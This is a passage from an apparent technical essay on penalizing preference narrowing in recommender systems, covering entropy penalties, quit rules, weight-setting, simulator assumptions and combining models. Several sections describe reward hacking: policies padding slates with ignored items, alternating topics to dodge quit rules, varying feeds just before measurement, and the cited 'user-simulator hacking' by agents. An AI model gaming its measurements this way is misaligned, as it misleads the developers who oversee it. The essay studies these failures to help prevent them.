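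The test conditions also favored the method. Half of the 10,000 logged histories came from a recommender that showed an even spread of content 80 percent of the time, so the networks' training data included many users under conditions close to the random baseline. Few real platforms have such logs. The networks were also given the correct choice model. Using a slightly wrong one made little difference, but a less accurate one gave worse results. Because the "true" users were a simulation with two attractors, the experiment shows that the method can recover one invented set of rules. As Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, it provides no evidence about how real people's preferences change.

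### A penalty on narrowing

The method penalizes change, and narrowing is only one kind of change. In the experiment, each person's preference is a single angle, so it has no variety to lose. With several topics, the distance can miss narrowing completely. Suppose a viewer's interest is 0.6 in cooking and 0.4 in chess, and a feed of only cooking videos leaves her interest in cooking unchanged while her interest in chess falls to zero. She picks only cooking videos, which are worth 0.6 to her under both her old and new preferences, so the distance from her initial preferences is zero.

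The distance can also penalize broadening. If a viewer starts at 0.9 for cooking and 0.1 for chess, then comes to like both at 0.5, every chess video she picks adds 0.4. If her tastes never change, all three parts of the objective are highest when the feed shows only her favourite topic.

A penalty on narrowing needs a measure of variety in it. One simple version subtracts the shortfall in entropy against a baseline:

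score = engagement − w × max(0, baseline entropy − entropy under the policy)

The weight w is how much engagement the developer would give up for one bit of entropy. Suppose the baseline is 1.6 bits and training could produce any of three policies.

| Policy | Engagement | Entropy | Shortfall | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.9 bits | 0.7 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| B | 9 | 1.5 bits | 0.1 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
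| C | 7 | 2.2 bits | 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

B has one unit less engagement than A and 0.6 bits less shortfall, so it scores higher than A once w exceeds 1/0.6, or 1.67. If the developer measures entropy with natural logarithms, this threshold becomes 2.40. Because of the max in the formula, variety beyond the baseline doesn't raise the score, so C scores higher than B only if w exceeds 20. Without the max, the extra variety would raise the score, and C would score higher than B once w exceeded 2.86.

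The developer also has to choose between the entropy of the slate and the entropy of the person's tastes. Slate entropy is available as soon as the policy produces the slate. Taste entropy comes from the transition rule and responds slowly, so a policy that looks only one step ahead can do little about it. Carroll and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained a short-sighted policy with their penalty. Its combined score was 12.90, compared with 16.05 for the policy that planned ahead. For a chat assistant, the same formula would work with belief responsiveness in place of entropy. The assistant would lose reward if its users came to give new evidence less weight than they would have without the assistant.

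Published penalties on entropy work a little differently. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) introduces DORL, which trains a policy on a user model learned from logs. Earlier methods of this kind subtract a penalty when the user model's predictions are uncertain, to stop the policy from exploiting the model's mistakes. But the predictions are least certain for rarely shown items, so this penalty can cause narrowing. As the researchers raised its weight, recommendations concentrated on the most popular categories.

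DORL therefore adds a second term:

reward = predicted reward − λ₁ × uncertainty + λ₂ × entropy term

The entropy term uses the logs to measure how varied the old recommender's next recommendations were after a person had seen a given set of recent items. The new policy is therefore rewarded for steering people into situations where the old recommender showed varied items, even if its own recommendations are not varied. The user model also treats interests as static, so the method can protect the variety of what people see but can't keep their tastes from narrowing.

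Two successors use entropy penalties. *DARLR* (2025) keeps the same one, while *Reward Balancing Revisited* (2025) calculates entropy from randomly chosen earlier steps and reduces the penalty's weight during a session. The weight starts at 1, falls to 0.57 after two steps and levels off at 0.5. A weight that grew with time would make more sense for narrowing that builds up over months.

### Simulated users who get bored and leave

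Some researchers keep the reward unchanged and instead make the simulated users quit when the system repeats itself. A policy trained to get more clicks then has to keep them interested. *CIRS* calls this "feel bored then quit". In its video environment, a session ends if too many of the last few videos share a tag with the current one. The researchers set by hand how many recent videos to check and how many matches end the session.

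During training, CIRS also calculates a person's satisfaction with a video by dividing her interest in it by 1 plus an overexposure score. If her interest is 0.8 and the score is 1, her satisfaction is 0.4. Each earlier video adds to the score an amount proportional to exp(−time since then × distance / τ), where distance measures how different the two videos' tags are and τ is a constant. If the tags are identical, the distance is zero, so the earlier video counts in full however far back in the sequence she saw it. Under this formula, she never recovers from boredom with an exact match, although the platform's own data showed higher satisfaction after a longer gap.

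*LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, January 2026) presents a recent example, LERL. A language model reads which categories a user has already seen and picks the categories for the next slate of recommendations. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then fills the slate with six items from those categories. The simulated users, based on data from the video app Kuaishou, stay for at most 20 rounds and lose one of their remaining rounds whenever two slates in a row contain items from the same category.

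LERL had the longest sessions and the highest total reward of nine methods on both datasets. The table shows results on the KuaiRec dataset for LERL and DNaIR, which reward diversity, and for TD3 and HAC, which do not. The last column is a rough estimate of each method's total reward if no user left early and the reward per round stayed the same.

| Method | Rounds | Reward per round | Total reward | Total over 20 rounds |
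|---|---|---|---|---|
| LERL | 16.40 | 0.637 | 10.51 | 12.7 |
| DNaIR | 13.11 | 0.710 | 9.24 | 14.2 |
| TD3 | 11.04 | 0.800 | 8.77 | 16.0 |
| HAC | 11.00 | 0.546 | 5.95 | 10.9 |

A session lasts exactly 11 rounds if every slate repeats a category from the one before, so HAC, which scored 11.00 with no variation, repeated a category every time. The number of rounds is therefore just another measure of repetition. LERL repeated a category about four times per session, which is good evidence that it avoids repetition when repetition is penalized.

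Whether this makes people more satisfied depends entirely on the quit rule. In the last column, TD3 moves from third place to first and LERL drops to third. On the other dataset, KuaiRand, LERL and DNaIR earned nearly the same reward per round (0.719 and 0.720), and LERL's lead of 12.28 to 9.82 came from its longer sessions. Xia and colleagues trained and tested every method in the same kind of simulator, so the results don't show how the methods would do with people who get bored in some other way or not at all.

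A quit rule acts as a penalty whose weight the developer never states. In LERL's simulator, each repetition loses the policy one round, which is worth about 0.6 to 0.7 in reward, and this weight changes if the reward per round changes. A policy can also get around the rule by alternating between slates of cooking and slates of chess. It never shows the same category twice in a row, so it can hold a person for all 20 rounds with only two topics. A viewer whose taste has narrowed so far that she wants only cooking would not leave at all, although she is the person the developer most wants to detect.

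### Setting the weight

An explicit penalty at least makes the developer state how much engagement they would give up for more variety, but nobody knows how much a bit of entropy is worth. One option is to train policies at many penalty weights and plot engagement against variety, so that whoever chooses the weight can see the trade-off. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) does this for polarization by varying how often a recommender shows content that differs from people's opinions. It simulates 100 people for 30 steps and repeats the simulation 200 times.

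Another option is to set a limit on the shortfall and let training find the weight. After each round of training, the program updates the weight as follows:

new w = max(0, old w + η × (shortfall − allowed shortfall))

Here η sets the size of each adjustment. The weight rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls once the policy meets it. *LWGR* (2026) uses this rule to keep a recommender from becoming worse than a reference model, and *HIPO* (2026) uses a similar one to make language models follow a system's instructions while they serve the user. The method applies directly to narrowing, though neither paper studies it. A limit of 0.2 bits is easier to defend than a choice of how many clicks one bit is worth.

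In the example with policies A and B, suppose the limit is 0.2 bits, η is 0.5 and the weight starts at 1. Policy A's shortfall exceeds the limit by 0.5 bits, so the weight rises by 0.25 at each update until it reaches 1.75 and training switches to B. B's shortfall is 0.1 bits below the limit, so the weight then falls by 0.05 at each update until it drops below 1.67 and training switches back to A. From then on, training produces A once for every five times it produces B. The average shortfall is 0.2 bits, but neither policy has that shortfall, and a developer who stops at the wrong moment releases A. With more policies to choose from, the swings would usually be smaller, but the developer should still check the final policy against the limit instead of relying on the average.

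A weight that is too low can do more than give a slightly worse trade-off. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, study a mathematical model in which a recommender gains engagement by agreeing with people. It pays penalties for polarization, for moving opinions away from where they would have settled without it, for strong recommendations, and for recommending opinions far from people's current ones. If each weight is the same for all people and topics, a stable best policy is guaranteed, in the basic version of the model, when

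P + D + C > (G + 2C)² / 4(F + C)

where G is the weight on engagement and P, D, F and C are the weights on the four penalties, in that order. With F and C both at 1 and G at 2, P and D together must exceed 1. If the company doubles G to 4 and leaves F and C at 1, P and D together must exceed 3.5, so doubling those two penalties may not be enough. Doubling all four would preserve the guarantee, because both sides of the condition would double.

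When the condition fails, the best-scoring policy may let opinions grow more extreme without limit, or there may be no best policy at all. Real opinions can't grow without limit, and the model is linear and isn't based on data, so the exact threshold means little for a real feed. Mariano and Frasca also assume that the recommender knows everyone's opinions. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024) uses only clicks instead, but it assumes opinions have settled before each new recommendation, which rules out the slow changes that a narrowing penalty is meant to catch.

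### How a penalty can fail

In the simplest failure, the policy adds variety that the viewer ignores. If she only picks cooking videos, the policy can avoid a penalty on low slate entropy by adding videos on other subjects. Training makes this likely, because a click on a chess video would replace a click on something she likes more. The policy therefore does best by choosing a chess video dull enough that she ignores it.

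Basing the penalty on the entropy of choices removes that incentive but creates another if simulated people have to pick something, as they did in Carroll and colleagues' experiment. A policy could show such a viewer only chess every third day, and the forced picks would make the viewer's history look varied, even though a real viewer would close the app. Carroll and colleagues suggest giving every slate an option to pick nothing, and a narrowing penalty on choices is meaningless without it.

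A penalty based on the entropy of tastes also has a problem, because entropy depends only on each topic's share of a viewer's total interest. If her interests in cooking and chess have both fallen to 0.05, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two topics, even though she hardly likes either. A policy could therefore satisfy the penalty by making her lose interest in both. The developer should record how strong her interests are as well as how evenly they are spread.

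Some penalties have no effect at any weight. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, study a recommender that never shows harmful items, though people who reject its suggestions may find harmful ones elsewhere. If p is the chance that a person accepts a suggestion and h is the harmful share of what she would otherwise choose, the objective is

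p − λ(1 − p)h

With fixed tastes, h is a constant, so the policy with the highest p is best for any λ, and the developer gets the same recommender as without the penalty. A penalty on narrowed tastes would also have no effect in a simulator where tastes can't change, because every policy would have the same shortfall.

Once tastes move towards whatever people consume, h depends on past recommendations and the penalty starts to matter. Chee and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated viewers in each of five film genres, counting a film as harmful if it had the most severe parental rating in any category. In science fiction, the policy that allowed for changing tastes had an acceptance rate of 81.2 percent and a harm rate of 3.7 percent, compared with 74.9 and 5.4 percent for the policy that assumed fixed tastes. The policy that allowed for changing tastes did better on both measures in every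 genre, so a penalty need not reduce engagement relative to a policy that models its users incorrectly. But for the viewers whose recommendations the researchers plotted, the better policy concentrated on films resembling the average harmless one, so the reduction in harm may have come with less variety.

A penalty may also be the wrong tool when the reward itself causes the narrowing. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, trained language models to recommend Amazon products, using scores from a conventional recommender as the reward. Among 15,750 shoppers for beauty products, the number of different items ranked first for at least one shopper fell from 1,317 to 837. The conventional recommender put 3,407 different beauty items first when it ranked the products itself. Accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who watched only accuracy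 would have missed the narrowing. For sports products, the number of different first-place items fell from 840 to 169.

The researchers traced much of the problem to the fact that some items score well with almost everybody. They split each score into the item's average over all shoppers and the part specific to one shopper. Training on the average alone left 32 different beauty items in first place. They then compared several remedies:

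| Reward | Beauty items in first place | Sports items in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 837 | 169 |
| Ten times the usual penalty for departing from the starting model | 847 | 192 |
| Penalty on popular items | 1,377 | 349 |
| Item's average removed | 1,830 | 699 |
| Average removed and scores rescaled | 1,915 | 1,652 |

The popularity penalty helped, but correcting the reward helped more. Penalizing departure from the starting model is a standard way to stop a model from exploiting its reward, but the tenfold penalty did almost nothing. Li and colleagues tried only two strengths of the popularity penalty, and a stronger one might have come closer to matching the corrected reward. They also measured variety across shoppers, not within one shopper's list.

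Simulated users can have the same flaw as those scores. If the choice model makes a few popular videos appealing to everyone, a policy trained on it will converge on those videos, and the developer will need a large entropy penalty to push it away from them. This is worth checking before adding the penalty. The developer can average each video's appeal over all the simulated people and train one policy on the averages alone.

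## When the simulator's assumptions decide what counts as harm

A penalty calculated from simulated people depends on the simulator in three ways. The transition rule determines how much narrowing appears. The baseline and the measure determine which changes count as harm. Training then searches for policies that score well, including some that do so only because the simulator is wrong.

Studies often vary several assumptions at once. Winecoff and colleagues compared four simulations of filter bubbles. Two attribute the bubbles to the feedback loop between a recommender and its own data. The other two, by Jiang and colleagues and by Aridor and colleagues, attribute them to how people form preferences and beliefs. The different user models seem to explain the disagreement, but the four studies also measured narrowing in different ways, so nobody can tell whether the conflicting conclusions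 come from the user models or the measures. A developer can avoid this problem by changing the transition rule, the measure and the baseline one at a time.

### The same policies with different people

In the earlier example, policy A had an engagement of 10 and an entropy shortfall of 0.7 bits, and policy B had 9 and 0.1. B scored higher once the penalty's weight exceeded 1.67. Now suppose that the policies, baseline and formula are the same, but people tire of whatever they see often, so their tastes stay fairly broad under either policy and both shortfalls are 0.1 bits. The penalty then lowers both scores equally. A still has one more unit of engagement, so it scores higher at any weight.

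A simulator can predict past behaviour well even if its assumptions about how people change are wrong. *EVOL* (2026) studies software that recommends exercises to students, using a simulated learner whose mastery of each concept changes with practice. It also reports results from four more copies of the simulator, trained from different random seeds and portions of the data. The copies predicted about as accurately as the original, scoring 0.700 to 0.708 against 0.704 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Yet the rank correlation between their estimates of how each student's mastery developed was only 0.62. These simulators all had the same design, so simulators built on rules as different as mere exposure and satiation could disagree much more.

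Choice models, which are easier to check, have a similar problem. Hazrati and Ricci noted in *Learning Choice Models for Simulating Users' Interactions with Recommender Systems* that researchers had proposed several plausible models without proving that any of them generates choices close to those of real users.

### Expertise, settled taste and entrenchment

Even with a perfect transition rule, the tester would still have to decide which changes are bad. Take three viewers whose interests all shift from 60 percent cooking, 20 percent chess and 20 percent astronomy to 80 percent cooking and 20 percent chess. Entropy falls from 1.37 to 0.72 bits for each of them, so a penalty on lost entropy would be the same for all three. But the first is training as a chef, and the second watched plenty of astronomy and found it dull. The third stopped seeing astronomy when the feed dropped it, and now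 assumes she wouldn't enjoy it. Most people would probably say the feed harmed only the third viewer.

With finer categories, the chef would no longer count as narrowed. Suppose she used to divide her cooking videos evenly between two cuisines and now divides them evenly among eight. If each cuisine counts as a category, her entropy rises from 1.97 bits (1.37 + 0.6 × 1) to 3.12 bits (0.72 + 0.8 × 3). But by the same method, someone who went from watching videos about two conspiracy theories to watching videos about eight wouldn't count as narrowed either. The developer has to decide which kinds of variety can make up for which losses.

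The other two viewers have identical interests today and differ only in their histories. A developer could offer both of them a few good astronomy videos and see who comes back for more. Without a test like this, the policy can score higher by interfering with all three viewers. At a weight of 2, a loss of 0.65 bits lowers the policy's score as much as losing 1.3 units of engagement, so preventing the chef from specializing raises the score whenever it reduces engagement by less than 1.3 units.

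Carroll and colleagues generalize this problem in their 2024 paper. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because his ordinary self never wants to see conspiracy material, while the conspiracy theorist he might become always does. The researchers also found that they could make the influence seem desirable by changing the example's story while keeping its mathematics. The mathematics alone may therefore not determine the right standard, and a simulator that stores tastes as numbers has the same limitation, however accurate the numbers are.

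Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards. One scores each step by the preferences the person has at that moment, which is roughly what a recommender trained on long-term engagement does. In the example, the first conspiracy video scores −100 by Bob's original preferences, and every later one scores +100 by his new ones, so the best policy over any period longer than two steps is to convert him. Judging by his initial preferences avoids that but can lock in whatever he believed at the start. A more cautious standard permits influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. They conclude that all eight standards either allow undesirable influence or are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

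Asking the person doesn't always help. In another of their examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The same problem arises in a feed when a viewer hides everything but chess until a tournament, then wants cooking videos a week before it.

Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without settling the theory. A developer could similarly list a few changes that nearly everyone would call harmful, such as coming to ignore good evidence, and penalize only those. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method instead penalizes departures from "safe shifts", which they acknowledge will penalize some harmless policies too.

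### How training finds the simulator's errors

Suppose the simulator's errors are random, and it is as likely to overstate a policy's shortfall as to understate it. This may do little damage when a developer tests a single policy. But if the developer tries 100 policies, all with a true shortfall of 0.7 bits, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits, the policy that looks best will appear to have a shortfall of about 0.45 bits. With 10,000 policies, the figure is about 0.31. Training can do more damage than this blind search because it keeps adjusting the policy in whatever direction raises the score.

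Errors about how quickly tastes recover would be especially easy to exploit. If simulated tastes widen again after a week of varied recommendations, while real tastes take a year, a policy can show users only cooking content for months and then vary the feed just before the simulator measures their tastes.

The clearest evidence of exploitation comes from language-model agents. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes "user-simulator hacking" in an agent trained to handle tasks such as retail orders. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customers during training, at a temperature of either 0.1 or 1.0. The agent's training reward rose faster and higher at 0.1, where the customers were more predictable. The researchers then tested both agents with customers played by GPT-4.1. On retail tasks, the score of the agent trained with predictable customers peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, although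 it stayed high with the original customers. The other agent's score held steady or improved, and eventually overtook it despite the lower training reward.

GPT-4.1 is itself a simulator, so that experiment doesn't show what real customers would do. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users and kept everything else the same, including the language models that scored the conversations. They then tested the trained assistants on 283 people. One simulator was an ordinary language model told to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

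The assistant trained with the role-player earned higher rewards from its training partner, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6 percent of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the learned simulator 58.1 percent of the time. The role-player's rewards were therefore a poor guide to what people wanted, though the study measured overall preference and not narrowing. On a benchmark of real conversations, adding personas to the role-player helped, but switching it to a larger model made little difference.

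Models that role-play users are often too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that they give uniformly positive feedback where people express some dissatisfaction, and that they create an "easy mode" for the systems under test. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that a system can learn to win such a user's approval without doing the task. A simulated viewer who likes everything would also give no sign that her feed had become monotonous.

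Some training methods exclude changes in the user by design. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), a recommender proposes several items and a simulator predicts the user's reaction to each from the same history. The researchers consider this an advantage because changes in the user's state can't confuse the comparison. This design is sensible for learning what the user likes now, but a test for narrowing has to measure those changes.

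### Comparing policies and ignoring the sizes

A developer who distrusts the simulator's numbers could use it only to rank policies. Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) argue in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* that very realistic users are not always necessary. They write that modelling people realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender, and that simple test users can isolate what the recommender does. One of their test users always takes the top item, another picks at random, and a third has an adjustable preference for popular items.

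The random picker chooses without preferences, so any trend in the items shown comes from the recommender. Yao and colleagues used it to test a large production system, starting each run with one random item. On average, that item was at the 50th percentile of popularity, and the first recommendation was about 34 percentile points higher. From there, average popularity fell slightly, to the 83rd percentile after 50 steps, but it rose in 41 percent of the runs. A test that covered only one step or reported only the average would have missed those rises. Extreme test users can also expose rare problems, such as a food recommender that encourages the few people who would skip meals for dessert.

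This is a good way to study exposure because nothing in it depends on how people change. Winecoff and colleagues distinguish two uses of simulation, and the distinction helps explain the method's limits. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay to decide whether to build a dam, and calibrated its flows to measurements from the real bay. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation didn't need to resemble any real city, because it was meant to show that a single preference about neighbours is enough to divide a neighbourhood. Yao's test users are closer to Schelling's residents, but a training penalty is more like the dam decision because the developer acts on the simulated amounts.

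In the two-policy example, A narrows people at least as much as B does under both models of them. That ranking alone doesn't justify choosing B, because B has less engagement and the gap in narrowing has to be large enough to outweigh that difference. In the shopping experiment of Zhao and colleagues, the simulated effects ranged from less than 1 percent of the real one to more than twice its size. Errors of the same proportions in the 0.6-bit gap between A and B would put the threshold anywhere from 0.77 to 417. A ranking is enough only if one policy is at least as good as the other on both engagement and narrowing.

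A simulator with unrealistic users can still rank systems correctly if the ranking doesn't depend on how those users behave. *AutoSim* (2026) tested a language model as a simulated search user. The model wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and its queries found almost none of the same passages. Yet when it judged which passages were relevant, its ranking of search systems agreed closely with that of the US standards agency NIST, with a correlation of up to 0.91. That ranking came from the model's good relevance judgements rather than its behaviour as a user. A ranking of systems by how much they narrow users' tastes depends directly on how simulated users behave and change, so unrealistic behaviour could make it wrong. In Curmei and colleagues' simulations, switching from fixed to changing tastes was enough to reverse the order of two recommenders.

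### Testing on people the policy has never met

A policy that exploits one simulator's quirks should do worse with another. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-playing users did much worse with the learned simulator, while the assistant trained with the learned simulator also did well with role-players it hadn't been trained with. These results matched those with real people, so testing with a second simulator can give an early warning without exposing anyone to the system.

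*MIMESIS* (2026) recommends judging a simulator partly by how well systems trained on it perform outside it. Across eight environments, agents trained with its purpose-built simulator outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 under all nine user models that neither group had encountered in training.

A small drop between simulators doesn't show that a policy works well, though. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes agents trained with simulated users of different strengths. In one test of a small model, the agents trained with weak users lost less performance when they moved from strong to weak users, but only because they had done worse with strong users. A policy that narrows everyone badly would also show a small drop, so the developer should compare the shortfalls under each simulator, not only the drop between them.

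The choice of measure can also change the result. In *SimRec* (2026), replacing one language model with another as the simulated user raised the share of relevant products in a recommender's top 100 by 0.78 percentage points, but lowered the rate at which its first product was right by 1.66 points.

Testing a policy on several simulators won't reveal errors that they all share. EVOL tested its recommenders on four other simulators, but all of them had the same architecture. A test for narrowing should include simulated users with different transition rules, such as mere exposure, satiation, a pull towards a baseline and no change. If a policy causes narrowing in one group but not another, the developer learns that the result depends on the rule. The policy may not have exploited an error, because the group it narrows could be the realistic one.

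### Penalizing what people see

A penalty on exposure can be calculated without inferring anyone's tastes. Once a system is live, developers can calculate the entropy of its slates from the log, and the result doesn't depend on their theory of preference change. During training, however, the simulated person's choices still influence the next slate, so the transition rule affects exposure indirectly.

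Some evidence suggests that repetition matters to people. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* examined the records of 27,285 users of a video app and 120,322 listeners on Last.fm. In nearly every group of similarly active people, those who saw or heard more repetition on a given day were less likely to return the next day. This is only a correlation, and it concerns satisfaction rather than narrowing. A viewer whose taste has narrowed to cooking might still return to her cooking feed every day.

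With an exposure penalty, the developer still has to choose the categories and the baseline, the trainee chef's slates would still be penalized, and a policy can still pad its slates with dull videos. This penalty is easier to verify than a taste penalty, but it is a less direct measure of the harm people worry about, because narrower exposure doesn't always change people. The measure is even less direct for chat assistants, because the number of arguments a user has seen is weak evidence of whether she weighed them.

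### Averages and worst cases

*Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) argues for simulating people's responses under a range of plausible and extreme conditions. A developer who does this still has to combine the results into one penalty. The table shows how the method of combining them changes the choice between A and B, assuming that their engagement stays the same.

| Method | A's shortfall | B's shortfall | B wins if the weight exceeds |
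|---|---|---|---|
| Original model only | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.67 |
| Satiation model only | 0.1 | 0.1 | No weight is enough |
| Equal average | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.33 |
| Worst case for each policy | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.67 |

If the developer gives the original model a probability q, the average gap between the policies is 0.6q and the threshold is 1/(0.6q). B then wins only if q is above 0.83 at a weight of 2, or above 0.33 at a weight of 5. Two developers with the same simulators and the same concern about narrowing could therefore release different policies because they disagree about psychology. Assigning probabilities to the models is a judgement, and so is ignoring the probabilities and using the worst case.

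The average of 0.4 bits can also mean two different things. If half of all viewers narrow and the other half get bored, 0.4 is A's true average shortfall, but half the audience loses 0.7. If all viewers are alike and the developer doesn't know which kind they are, the true shortfall is either 0.7 or 0.1, not 0.4. More data would help reduce that uncertainty, but if the audience is mixed, the developer would still have to decide how much harm to some viewers is acceptable for the sake of the others.

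People seem to differ in how they choose. Ungruh and colleagues compared 14 choice models under a common recommender, and the model that was most often the best fit was best for only 25.8 percent of people. They then gave each person her own best model and tried four other recommenders. The match between simulated and real film genres improved slightly with three of them, for example from 0.873 to 0.878. This gain may be overstated, because they chose each person's model using the same real history that they later scored it on.

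Judging policies by their worst case requires no probabilities, but the result depends heavily on which models the developer includes. Suppose she adds a third model in which tastes amplify themselves and both policies narrow people badly, with shortfalls of 1.2 for A and 1.1 for B. These become the worst cases, and because they differ by only 0.1, the method chooses B only with a weight above 10. Adding a more pessimistic model has therefore made this cautious method less likely to choose B, even though B narrows people less.

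Another method avoids this problem. For each model, the developer calculates how far each policy's score falls below the better policy's score, then picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smaller. With this method, the developer picks B whenever the weight is above 3.33, with or without the third model. But this threshold is twice the worst-case method's threshold with the first two models, so by choosing it the developer is again deciding how much protection people get.

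Mathematical guarantees don't remove the need for such choices. The paper on the Matthew effect describes a guarantee from earlier work for rewards that include a penalty for uncertainty. If that penalty is at least as large as the gap between each policy's simulated and real reward, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the best policy's penalty. To apply this guarantee to narrowing, the developer would need an upper limit on how wrong the transition rule could be, which ordinary logs don't provide.

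### Correcting the simulator after a small release

A developer could also release policy A to a few randomly chosen viewers, show them a mixed slate some months later, and compare their choices with the simulators' predictions. Suppose the original model predicts that 70 percent will pick their main topic and the satiation model predicts 50 percent. If 32 of 50 viewers pick it, that result is about 4.8 times as likely under the original model as under the satiation model. A developer who had thought the two models equally likely should now give the original model a probability of 0.83, which lowers the threshold for B from 3.33 to 2.01.

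More data can make the developer confident in a wrong model. If 640 of 1,000 viewers pick their main topic, the odds in favour of the original model over the satiation model are about 45 trillion to 1. Yet the original model predicted 700, and chance would almost never produce a difference of 60. If 70 percent of viewers followed the original model and 30 percent followed the satiation model, the expected number would be exactly 640, and the threshold for B would be 2.38 instead of 1.67. The developer should therefore check whether the favoured model fits the data, not only whether it fits better than its rivals.

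A simpler correction is to rescale the simulator's results, but there is no particular reason to expect a factor measured on clicks to hold for tastes. The best simulator in Zhao and colleagues' experiment reproduced 71 percent of a real effect on clicks, so a developer could multiply the effects it predicts on clicks by 1.4.

The release also has to last long enough for tastes to change, and some participants may suffer the harm the developer is trying to prevent. Withdrawing the policy might not undo that harm, as the trial on X suggests. A new policy trained on the corrected simulator may exploit its remaining errors, so it needs a monitored release too.
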